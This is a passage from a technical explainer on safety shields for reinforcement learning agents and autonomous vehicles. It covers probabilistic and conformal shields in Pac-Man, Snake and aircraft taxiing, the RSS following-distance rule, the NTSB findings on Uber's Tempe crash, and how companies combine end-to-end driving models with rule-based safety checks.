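where $\delta$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\delta = 1$ only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta = 0$ the shield blocks nothing. With $\delta = 0.5$ the agent may take up to twice the smallest possible risk. If the safest action has a 1% risk, it may choose one with 2%. If the safest action has a 20% risk, it may choose one with 40%.

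Since the threshold is relative to the safest action, at least one action is always allowed. A fixed limit of 5% would block every action whenever all of them were riskier than that. But the relative threshold allows more risk when the safest action is itself riskier, and if the safest action has no risk, any $\delta$ above zero blocks every action that has some.

The dots that Pac-Man eats affect the score but not whether a ghost catches him. Leaving them out shrinks the model of one maze from about $10^{50}$ states to $10^{12}$. This is still too many to handle directly, so Jansen and colleagues look only ten steps ahead, analyse each position separately, and compute the risk from each ghost on its own before combining the results. Even so, the largest maze took about six hours on one processor core. The short horizon also helps distinguish safer actions from riskier ones, because over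 unlimited time a ghost is often certain to catch Pac-Man, which would make all actions look equally bad.

The table gives average results over 300 training games.

| Maze | Ghosts | Score without shield | Score with shield | Wins without shield | Wins with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17×6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17×10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
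| 27×25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

The shield raised the score in every maze, but it hardly helped Pac-Man win against three or four ghosts. They can surround him slowly, and by the time the danger is ten steps away it may be too late to escape.

If the agent stops making progress, Jansen and colleagues suggest lowering $\delta$ until it makes progress again. This lets the agent take more risk when its score stalls, so a designer who cares most about safety should set a minimum value for $\delta$.

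### Computing the shield while the agent moves

A shield computed in advance covers every situation, including the many that the agent never reaches. In *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020) instead compute the shield while the agent operates. For example, a robot that enters a corridor doesn't have to decide where to go next until it reaches the other end. In the meantime, a program can work out where the other robots might be by then and how risky each option would be.

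In two-player Snake, looking up to 17 steps ahead always took less than a second. The time grows exponentially with the number of steps, so looking 20 steps ahead took up to about 3 seconds, and looking almost 30 steps ahead took more than 10 seconds on average. The length of the snakes hardly affected the time, even though longer snakes greatly increase the number of possible positions.

With a 15-step horizon, the agent never lost a training game through a collision. After training, it won about 96% of its games, compared with 54% for an agent without a shield. The comparison is a little unfair because the agents' only input was the distance to the next apple, so the unshielded agent couldn't learn to avoid the other snake.

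The 2022 paper describes the limitations of the approach. The time needed to compute the shield has no guaranteed upper bound, so the agent must be able to wait safely until the shield is ready. A robot can do this by stopping in a corridor, but an aircraft in flight can't. If the agent must decide at every step, there is almost no time to compute and the number of possible futures grows very quickly.

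### Limiting the total risk

A limit on the risk of each action doesn't limit the risk of the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) demonstrates this with a small model that can be pictured as a robot passing three points. At each of the first two points, the robot can choose between a safe action and one with a 10% risk of a crash. At the third, a 10% risk is unavoidable.

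If the robot takes the first risky action and then the safe action at the second point, its total risk is $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 19\%$. This is less than twice the minimum of 10%, so a shield with $\delta = 0.5$ permits the first risky action. At the second point, the shield permits the second risky action by the same calculation. A robot that takes both risky actions crashes with a probability of $1 - 0.9^3 = 27.1\%$. If the designer wanted a crash probability of at most 20%, the shield should have allowed either risky action but not both, which requires it to record what the robot did at the first point.

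Heck and colleagues conclude that no shield, even one with memory, can both guarantee a risk limit between 0 and 100% and leave every acceptable policy alone. Suppose a coin toss sends the robot into the left or the right corridor, each corridor has one safe action and one that causes a certain crash, and the designer accepts a 50% risk of crashing. A policy that crashes in only one corridor is acceptable, but a policy that crashes in both is not. When the robot is about to crash on the left, the shield has no information about what the robot would have done on the right. If the shield steps in, it interferes with the policy that crashes only on the left. If it doesn't, it has to step in on the right to keep the risk within 50%, and there it interferes with the policy that crashes only on the right. The minimal-interference result for the water tank holds only because its limit is zero.

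One proposed kind of shield starts by permitting only the safest actions and then adds choices that the agent has tried to make. It keeps an addition only if the worst policy it now permits stays within the safety limit. The shield has to wait until the end of a run before permitting anything new. If it updated during a run, it could, for example, permit a robot to crash in whichever corridor the robot had entered.

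In a simulated drone delivery with 1,859 states and a 20% limit on the risk of crashing, the unshielded agent had a 24% risk. A shield that tolerated no avoidable risk permitted only 21% of the agent's choices. A shield with a threshold for each step let the agent act as if it had no shield, so its risk exceeded the limit. The new shield kept the risk to about 16% and permitted 54% of the choices.

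Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead give the agent a *violation budget*, the probability of breaking the rule that it may still use up. With a budget of $y$, the agent may take action $a$ only if it can assign budgets $v(s')$ to the possible next states so that

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \;\le\; y.$$

A crash counts as a budget of 1, and every other state needs a budget of at least the lowest risk achievable from it. In the three-point example, the robot starts with a budget of 0.2. Taking the first risky action leaves $(0.2 - 0.1)/0.9 \approx 0.11$ for the second point. The second risky action would need a budget of 0.19, so the shield blocks it. If the robot takes the safe action at the first point, it still has 0.2 and may take the second risky action.

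This shield permits every acceptable policy, and it doesn't contradict the impossibility proof, because the agent must specify in advance how it will use its budget. Before the coin toss, it must assign the whole budget to one corridor. However, the agent has to learn to manage the budget, so the shield no longer works with a policy that was already trained without it.

### How large the models can be

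Exact methods still need fairly small models. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tests its shields on models with between 81 and about 100,000 states, with a permitted risk between 0.1% and 5%. Heck and colleagues tested models with up to 87,000 states. Their shields needed less than 500 megabytes of extra memory and could check at least 700 choices a second. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) splits the model into connected parts that computers can process in parallel.

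Adding agents can also make a model too large. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) gives each robot its own shield, and the shields merge when robots come close to one another and split when they move apart. Shields that stay separate make robots wait at the borders between them, because neither shield can account for what the other will permit. If all the robots gather in one place, though, the method still needs one large shield.

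### Learning the model

The shields described so far need a person to supply the model. A program can instead estimate the model from experience, but then the guarantee depends on how much data the program has. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues try each action in each state of a simulator between 10 and 20,000 times. From the results, they compute a range for each probability in the model, wide enough that all the true values lie within their ranges with 95% confidence. The shield then assumes the worst values in those ranges.

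In tests, these cautious shields kept the risk within the limit, but with few samples they also reduced the reward. In one version of Pac-Man, the ranges were at first so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Shields that used single best estimates earned more but often broke the limit when samples were scarce. Each safety figure comes from only 15 test runs, so the tests can't confirm that the risk is very small. The case for the cautious shields therefore rests mainly on the proof.

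Without a simulator, the agent must gather the data while it is at risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) study this case in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their program is given the possible transitions but not their probabilities, and it rebuilds the shield after every 1,000 training runs. They tested it on five tasks with 202 to 2,000 states.

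In two of the tasks, taking risks brings more reward. In "gravity", the agent earns points at checkpoints near a gravity well that may pull it in. In "crossroads", it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road on which it may slip, then follows that road for 100 steps. The table shows how the final policies performed with different shield lookahead distances.

| Steps ahead | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe runs | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe runs |
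|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24.6 | 47.1% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 50 | 19.4 | 13.2% | 9.6 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.0% | 5.1 | 0.0% |
| 200 | 1.2 | 1.5% | 5.1 | 0.0% |

In gravity, each gain in safety reduced reward, and the safest setting left almost none. In crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead was no safer than one that looked 6 ahead, because the danger lay along a 100-step road. A designer who tested only a few short horizons might have concluded that looking further wouldn't help.

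A shield built from the true probabilities earned a reward of 19.9 in gravity, with 4.5% unsafe runs. The learned shield with the same horizon earned 8.3 at about the same risk, so not knowing the probabilities reduced the reward by more than half.

A cautious shield also slows down the learning of the model. It blocks actions known to be dangerous, but also actions the agent hasn't tried often enough, which prevents the agent from collecting more data about these rarely tried actions. Brorholt and colleagues found that large parts of an environment can stay unexplored this way even if they are safe. They therefore let the agent take a random action 5% of the time without the shield checking it.

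## Shielding an aircraft taxiing system that sees through a camera

The shields for the water tank, Pac-Man and Snake got the true state from a simulator. A shield on a real vehicle has to rely on a labelling function, which is often a neural network that makes mistakes. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built a shield that accounts for these mistakes and tested it on a system that uses a camera to keep an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway.

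Scarbro and colleagues used a small wheeled robot in a simulator to stand in for the aircraft. They placed it at random on a taxiway and collected 5,500 camera images, each with the robot's true position and heading. They sorted the positions into five bands from far left to far right, and the headings into left, straight ahead and right, which gives 15 states. Then they trained a neural network to predict the band and heading from the image. At each step the aircraft moves forward and either goes straight or turns left or right. It fails if it leaves the taxiway or rotates too far from the centreline.

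### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* replaces a model's single best guess with a set of guesses that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 95%. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. Scarbro and colleagues use a standard version from Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*.

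The designer sets aside some labelled images that the network didn't train on, here 15% of the total, or 825. For each of these *calibration* images, the designer computes a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the network gave to the right answer. A high score means that the network was badly wrong. Let $n$ be the number of calibration images and $\alpha$ the error rate the designer will accept. The designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position

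$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Call this score $q$. For a new image, the set contains every answer to which the network gives a probability of at least $1-q$.

This works because, if the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to land in any of the 826 places in the combined ranking. With $\alpha = 5\%$, $k$ is 785, so the score has a 785/826 chance, or just over 95%, of landing in one of the lowest 785 places. Whenever it does, the set contains the right answer.

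Suppose the network assigns a probability of 100% to the aircraft being far left, and probabilities of 50% to a left heading, 44% to straight ahead and 6% to right. If the score in position 785 is 0.92, the set contains every heading with a probability of at least 8%, so it contains left and straight ahead. At a confidence level of 99.5%, $k$ rises to 822. If the score in that position is 0.97, the cutoff drops to 3% and the set contains all three headings.

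The confidence level is an average over all images. Suppose the set contains the right answer for 99% of images taken near the centreline but for only 59% of those taken near the edge. If a tenth of the images come from near the edge, the average is still 95%, even though the aircraft is most at risk there. Angelopoulos and Bates cite proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for every individual input if the data can follow any continuous distribution.

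A designer could at least calibrate separately for each of the 15 states, but this needs more data. A useful set at 99.5% confidence requires at least 199 calibration images per state, and 825 images give an average of 55 per state.

### Permitting only what is safe in every predicted state

Scarbro and colleagues start with an ordinary shield for an aircraft that always knows its state. Let $\sigma(s,a)$ be the lowest probability of failing within the next five steps that the aircraft can still achieve after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The shield permits the actions

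$$\Delta(s) = \{\, a : \sigma(s,a) \le \lambda \,\}.$$

Unlike the limit of Jansen and colleagues, $\lambda$ is fixed, so the shield may permit no action at all.

The full shield takes a set $\bar s$ of predicted states and permits an action only if the ordinary shield permits it in all of them:

$$\hat\Delta(\bar s) = \bigcap_{s \in \bar s} \Delta(s).$$

The 15 states can form 32,767 non-empty sets, so working out the permitted actions only for the sets that occur can save computation.

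The table shows what each action does when the aircraft is far left, if it carries out every command correctly.

| True heading | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | Safe | Leaves the taxiway | Safe |
| Left | Leaves the taxiway | Rotates too far | Safe |
| Right | Safe | Safe | Rotates too far |

In the example above, the set at 95% confidence contains the headings left and straight ahead. Turning right is safe for both headings, so the shield permits it. At 99.5% confidence, the set also contains the heading right, and turning right from that heading is a failure. No action is safe for all three headings, so the shield permits nothing and the aircraft is *stuck*.

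The taxiing model also includes wind and actuator errors, which replace a command with each of the other two 5% of the time. These errors don't help the stuck aircraft, because each unsafe command in the table still fails at least 90% of the time, and the highest limit that Scarbro and colleagues tested was 30%.

The paper leaves open what a stuck aircraft should do. It could stop, take another image or call a human operator. Stopping is usually acceptable on a taxiway, so getting stuck there mainly causes delays rather than safety problems.

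### A bound on failure over many steps

For an aircraft that always knows its state, Scarbro and colleagues prove a limit on the total risk. If the aircraft starts in a state with a permitted action and can't reach a stuck state, its probability of failing within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^n.$$

Over 30 steps, the upper bound on the risk is about 0.96 with $\lambda = 0.1$, which is too high to be a useful guarantee, and about 0.26 with $\lambda = 0.01$. To guarantee a risk of at most 5%, $\lambda$ would have to be about 0.0017.

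The true risk can be much lower than the bound, but no better bound holds for every system, because the risk equals the bound when a system has only one action, which fails with probability $\lambda$ at each step. Looking further ahead when building the shield may make a particular system safer, but it doesn't improve the bound.

A limit of 0.01 is too low for the taxiing model. Once the aircraft is heading left, every command has at least a 5% chance of turning it further left, which counts as a failure. A shield with $\lambda = 0.01$ therefore permits no command in that state, and a gust can put the aircraft there on its first step. This violates the theorem's assumption that the aircraft can't get stuck. The bound is more useful for systems in which the risk per step can be very small and the task is short.

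Scarbro and colleagues also show that the chance of getting stuck has no general limit. They construct a system in which an agent that obeys the shield is almost certain to get stuck, even though it always knows its state.

### Failing, getting stuck and finishing

To test the full shield, they estimated from the test images how often each true state leads to each predicted set. They then used a *model checker*, a program that computes probabilities from a model of the system, to find the chances of failing, getting stuck and finishing in runs of up to 30 steps. They compared the results with a shield that uses only the network's top prediction. That shield always permits at least one action, so it never gets stuck.

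Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% and 99.5% made failures rarer, but it made the predicted sets larger, so the aircraft got stuck more often. Lowering $\lambda$ from 0.3 to 0.1 also made it get stuck more often, though at 95% confidence this increase was small and the stricter limit reduced failures. The aircraft also finished more often at 95% confidence than with the trusting shield, but at the higher levels it finished less often because it was very likely to get stuck.

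In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) tested the conformal shield with a trained controller in 200 runs of 20 steps at each setting. At 95% confidence, the aircraft failed in 75% of runs, finished in 25% and never got stuck. At 99.5%, it failed in 12.5%, finished in 2% and got stuck in 85.5%. So the higher confidence level prevented failures mainly by stopping the aircraft.

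### Gaps in the guarantee

The 95% guarantee holds only if the aircraft sees the same mix of images in use as in calibration. But the shield changes where the aircraft goes, and therefore which images it sees. In the earlier example, where coverage was 99% near the centreline and 59% near the edge, an aircraft that spends 30% of its time near the edge would have only 87% coverage. Scarbro and colleagues suggest running the shielded aircraft in simulation, collecting new calibration images, recalibrating and repeating. They haven't tested whether this process converges or restores the guarantee.

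Even with the right calibration images, the guarantee they hope for would cover only one action at a time. The chosen action would very likely leave the aircraft a safe way to continue, assuming the aircraft perceives its state perfectly from then on. They have no result that limits the risk of a whole run when perception is imperfect.

The model checker's figures also depend on the simplifying assumption that the network's errors at successive steps are independent once the true states are known. But consecutive camera images look alike, so a patch of glare could cause the same mistake several times in a row.

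### Using earlier images as well

The conformal shield handles each image separately and treats every state in the predicted set alike, whether its probability is 49% or barely above the cutoff. Scarbro and Mangal instead track a *belief*, the probability of each state given all the actions and network outputs so far. A system whose true state is hidden like this is called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP.

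Updating the belief requires the network's error rates, such as how often it outputs "heading left" when the aircraft is heading right. Each state has its own rates, so they don't change just because the aircraft visits some states more often, which avoids the main problem with the conformal guarantee. The rates must still be estimated from a limited number of images, so Scarbro and Mangal give each one a range instead of a single value. These ranges produce many possible beliefs, and the shield permits an action only if the probability that it is safe is at least $\beta$ under all of them.

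One of their numerical examples can be applied to the aircraft on the far left. Suppose the probability that it is heading left is between 40% and 60%, and otherwise it is heading right. The network outputs "left" for 70% to 90% of left headings and for 20% to 40% of right headings. It now outputs "left". If we ignore the aircraft's movement, the lowest possible probability that it is heading left is

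$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 54\%,$$

and the highest is about 87%. Turning right is safe only if the aircraft is heading left, so the shield permits it with $\beta = 0.5$ and blocks it with $\beta = 0.6$. A conformal shield with both headings in its set would permit nothing.

The table shows results for the taxiing task over 20 steps, using error rates from an earlier taxiing network. It lists each shield at the setting where it failed least often.

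| Shield | Failed | Got stuck | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest output only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Which states are possible, without probabilities | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| One belief, from single best estimates of the error rates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| All beliefs within the ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |

Remembering earlier outputs let the aircraft finish about half of its runs, but it still failed in at least a quarter of them. With a slightly lower $\beta$, the shield with one belief got stuck in only 1% of runs, finished 63%, and failed about as often as before. The ranges therefore reduce failures but also stop some runs that would have ended well.

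On the simulated robot's images, the conformal shield finished at most 25% of its runs. The shield with ranges finished 22%, failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. The shield with one belief finished 38% but failed in 47%.

The shield with ranges, unlike the conformal shield, has a guarantee for whole runs. If the true error rates lie within the ranges, the probability of staying safe for $n$ steps is at least $(\beta\gamma)^n$, where $\gamma$ is the lowest probability that an action permitted in the true state keeps the system safe for one more step. In the models tested, $\gamma$ was 1, so all the failures came from errors in perception. With $\beta = 0.95$ and 20 steps, the guaranteed minimum is only 36%, but the aircraft avoided failure in 66% of the test runs.

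The guarantee also assumes that the designer knows exactly how the system moves and can describe it with a finite number of states. Rain or darkness may push the error rates outside the ranges, in which case the guarantee no longer applies.

The method is also slow. It took about 83 milliseconds per decision in the taxiing task, compared with 9 microseconds for the shield with one belief, and was too slow for a pole-balancing task with 82 states. A faster version checks only a sample of the possible beliefs, so it has no such guarantee.

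How well a shield works depends heavily on perception. In the pole-balancing task, a single output nearly identifies the state, and every shield that could run finished at least 97% of its runs. In the taxiing task, several states often remain plausible, and a shield can't recover information that the camera image or the network has lost. A better camera or network would probably help the aircraft more than a better shield.

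### Rare events and repeated readings

Errors in the labelling function also matter when the abstraction guides learning. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* studies agents that learn a *reward machine*, a small automaton that tracks progress through a task with several stages. In one task, the agent must find a coffee machine on a grid of 108 cells, two of which have one. Its sensor is right 99% of the time in cells with a machine and in cells without one. When the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there really is coffee is

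$$\frac{0.99 \times 2}{0.99 \times 2 + 0.01 \times 106} \approx 65\%.$$

False alarms are common because far more cells lack coffee than contain it. A shield that detects a rare danger has the same problem. If the danger is as rare as coffee is here, about one in three alarms from a 99% accurate detector is false, and each false alarm may block a useful action.

A simple remedy is to count an event as real only if its probability is above a threshold. In an experiment with 80% sensor confidence, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 excluded every detection, so the agent learned nothing. Keeping the probabilities made a threshold unnecessary, but errors still affected long tasks. When the agent had to visit a series of places in order, it did well with up to three, started to struggle with four and did much worse with five.

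Keeping the probabilities can also make a system overconfident. If the agent stays in the same cell and gets the same 65% reading three times, its belief that it has found coffee rises from 65% to 88% and then to 96%, because the update treats each reading as new evidence. This had little effect in the paper's experiments, but it could matter if a stuck aircraft takes another image from the same spot and the network repeats its mistake. A belief-based shield would then assign more probability to the wrong state and might permit a dangerous move. Another network can learn to account for such repetition, but training it requires correct labels. A simulator can provide them, but on a real taxiway someone would have to measure the aircraft's position and heading another way.

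## Driving rules stated over detected vehicles and pedestrians

The taxiing aircraft's model covered only its own position and heading. A car in city traffic must also account for dozens of other road users, so engineers usually describe its situation with a list of objects. In the traditional *modular* design, *perception* software builds this list from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Each entry gives an object's class (such as "vehicle" or "pedestrian"), position, size and speed. *Prediction* software adds each object's likely path over the next few seconds. *Planning* software then chooses a path for the car, and a controller turns that path into steering, throttle and braking.

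A rule like "keep a safe distance from the car in front" is easy to state using a list of detected vehicles and pedestrians, but somebody has to decide what distance is safe.

### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance and self-driving company Mobileye, proposes a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). No car can rule out every accident. For example, a car surrounded by others on a busy motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS therefore requires only that a car never cause an accident. The car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or force its right of way. It must also take care where visibility is limited and avoid any accident that it can avoid without causing another.

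To avoid hitting the car in front, a car has to be ready for it to brake hard without warning. The rear car needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it speeds up during that time. The smallest safe gap is then

$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\,\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}\,a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2\,b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2\,b_{\max}} \right]_+ .$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The rear car accelerates by at most $a_{\text{accel}}$ while it responds and then brakes by at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes by at most $b_{\max}$. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third gives its braking distance, and the last gives the front car's. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

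Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car responds within 0.5 seconds, accelerates by up to 2 m/s² in that time and then brakes by at least 4 m/s². The front car brakes by at most 8 m/s². The minimum gap in metres is

$$10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} \approx 40.4,$$

or about two seconds of driving.

When the gap drops below the minimum, the rear car has to start braking within its response time and continue until it has stopped or the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that does this never hits the one in front, as long as the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than $b_{\max}$. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this with a proof-checking program. Like the water tank's limits, the formula gives the last point at which a safe action still exists. The formula is also easy to apply in traffic, because each nearby car puts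 an upper limit on acceleration and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all.

The answer depends heavily on numbers that people have to choose. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| None | 40.4 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 56.5 m |
| Rear car brakes by at least 6 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| Front car brakes by at most 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
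| Front car brakes by at most 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 65.4 m |

The rear car can't know how hard the front car can brake. Assuming very hard braking keeps the rear car safe behind more of the cars on the road, but makes it drive too defensively. At the extreme, it must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set these assumed values. An advantage of an explicit rule is that a regulator can change one value and calculate the effect on every following distance.

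But the proof can't show that the chosen values are right. A Volvo XC90 can brake at about 9.8 m/s² on a good surface, according to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). A car following that Volvo at 20 m/s would need a gap of 45.0 metres, so a gap of 40.4 metres would be too short.

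The speeds in the formula also have to be right. If perception overestimates the front car's speed by 2 m/s, the calculated minimum falls to 35.1 metres. A designer can allow for small errors like this statistically, as with the taxiing aircraft, but it is harder to allow for an object that the software misclassifies.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo test car that Uber had fitted with its own driving software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

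Uber's software predicted paths from an object's previous positions and from a goal that depended on its class. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its previous positions. Objects of the class "other" had no goal, so the software treated them as stationary. The NTSB reconstructed what happened from the car's records:

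| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
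| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

With 1.5 seconds left, the software planned to steer around her. With 1.2 seconds left, that was no longer possible, and braking in time would have exceeded the limits Uber had set. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried about false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The safety operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

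The wrong classes mattered so much because the software used an object's class to predict its movement. Her successive positions alone showed that something was crossing the road. Under Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly the car could brake, it needed about 42 metres to stop from 44.6 mph. It was still nearly 50 metres from her 2.5 seconds before the impact, when the software classified her as a bicycle and predicted that she would stay in the next lane. A correct prediction at that moment could have left enough room to stop. A rule against driving into anything in the car's path wouldn't have helped, because the software placed her outside that path until 1.5 seconds before the impact.

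Correct classification might not have been enough either. Uber's design didn't consider jaywalking and assigned no goal to pedestrians who were away from a crosswalk. The software could use only their measured speed to predict that they would cross, and only if it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which removed an independent check. After the crash, Uber made that system available again and changed its software to keep an object's previous positions when reclassifying it.

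The object list did make the failure easy to find, because investigators could go through the classes and predicted paths in order and identify the design choice that erased the record of her movement. With a purely end-to-end driving system, they would have had only the sensor data and the driving commands.

### The case for end-to-end driving

The Tempe crash also supports an argument against modular design. The lidar data showed that the woman was moving, but the planner received "other, stationary". An end-to-end network has no hand-written interface where information can be lost in this way. Training can also use errors in the driving commands to adjust the parts that process the images, so the network can learn which details matter.

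Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, made this case in an October 2025 post that wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025) reproduces. In one of his examples, a flock of chickens wants to cross the road while a group of geese wants to stay where it is. A planner that receives only the label "bird" and a position for each animal can't determine which group to wait for. A designer could add a field for intention, but would have to foresee that it matters. In another example, a car must either drive through a large puddle or briefly enter the empty oncoming lane. Elluswamy argues that such trade-offs are easier to learn from human drivers than to write down.

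Waymo's software uses explicit objects, but its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, agrees that hand-made categories are not enough. He told Understanding AI, in *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, that one can't just list every variable needed to drive well. Waymo's software therefore learns much of how to represent each object.

The other main argument is that learned systems improve with more data. Tesla's cars together do the equivalent of 500 years of driving each day, and Tesla selects unusual situations from that driving for training. Elluswamy describes a car that started braking on a wet road because the vehicle ahead might skid, hit the barrier and bounce back into the car's path.

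Tesla picked these examples, and they don't show how often the system gets such situations right. Elluswamy himself calls it extremely challenging to learn the right causes without picking up spurious correlations, like those that led the Pong agents to follow the opponent's paddle. His argument is also stronger for rules that are hard to write down, such as when to avoid a puddle, than for simple ones like a minimum following distance. A company can let a network learn when to avoid puddles and still have a separate component check the following distance.

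An "end-to-end" driving system can still represent objects explicitly. Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov points out that the term describes how a system is trained, and that a system made of several modules can be trained this way too. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that three well-known "end-to-end" research systems, TransFuser, UniAD and LAV, also train on intermediate tasks such as perception.

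### What the companies use now

Waymo's driverless taxis use a learned driving model and a separate check on their planned paths. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), Waymo trains the parts of its model together, and they exchange *embeddings*, which are learned lists of numbers. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the layout of the road, which help the car check its planned paths as it drives. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows the same combination of objects and embeddings.

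Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a check that compares every planned path with physical limits and traffic laws and blocks paths that break them. It calls this check "non-negotiable". In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who heads Waymo's onboard software, argues that even the best models hallucinate and that a car can't undo a mistake.

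Waymo describes its check as an AI-based system that uses reinforcement learning, so it is more than a short list of readable rules. The company calls the check independent, but in the 2025 document the main model supplies signals to it, so a perception error might affect both.

Mobileye keeps more of the modular design. Mobileye's *Compound AI* (2025) describes separate models for sensing, planning and acting, with some end-to-end learning. RSS remains as a set of safety principles that the system doesn't have to learn. Schwiger (2026) reports in *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems* that in January 2026 the company announced a slower component for understanding context, which it keeps separate from fast safety decisions.

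NVIDIA sells carmakers software with two complete systems. An end-to-end model does the main driving, and a classical system with its own perception and planning runs beside it as a safeguard. Mercedes-Benz uses this design in its CLA. Soares reports in *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV* that the company also plans to use it in an S-Class for robotaxis.

Tesla is the most open about relying on a single network. Elluswamy writes that the network can also produce interpretable outputs, including a three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene in about 220 milliseconds and explanations in words, which help engineers find faults. But his post describes no component that checks the driving commands against rules, and interpretable outputs can't stop the car unless some component enforces rules based on them.

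Wayve, a British company, also trains one model for the whole driving task. IoT Insider reported that in September 2026 it began offering rides in London through Uber, with a trained driver supervising. Wayve's system diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", but Understanding AI found no details of what it does, so outsiders can't tell whether the sub-system works with explicit objects or enforces any rules.

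### The same driver with and without rules

*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator to compare the same driver with and without a safety check, which none of these company documents does. It adds a *guard* to TFv6, a leading end-to-end research driver, without changing the driver's network. The guard reads radar data and the object detections, road map and planned path that the network already produces. Five rules, covering collisions, speed limits, red lights, pedestrians and sharp steering, use this information to set limits on throttle, braking and steering. If TFv6's command breaks a limit, the guard replaces it with the closest command that doesn't.

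Several of the limits come from the highest speed at which the car can still stop within a distance $d$ when it brakes at a rate $b$:

$$v_{\text{stop}} = \sqrt{2\,b\,d}.$$

If a red light is 30 metres away and the car can brake at 5 m/s², the highest speed from which it can stop before the light is about 17 m/s. A car going faster has to brake.

The collision rule uses camera detections, which are labelled by class, and radar, which detects solid objects without classifying them. It considers only objects near the planned path, so parked cars at the roadside don't make the car brake. In one test, TFv6 accelerated towards a wall painted to look like open road, and the guard intervened because the radar detected the wall.

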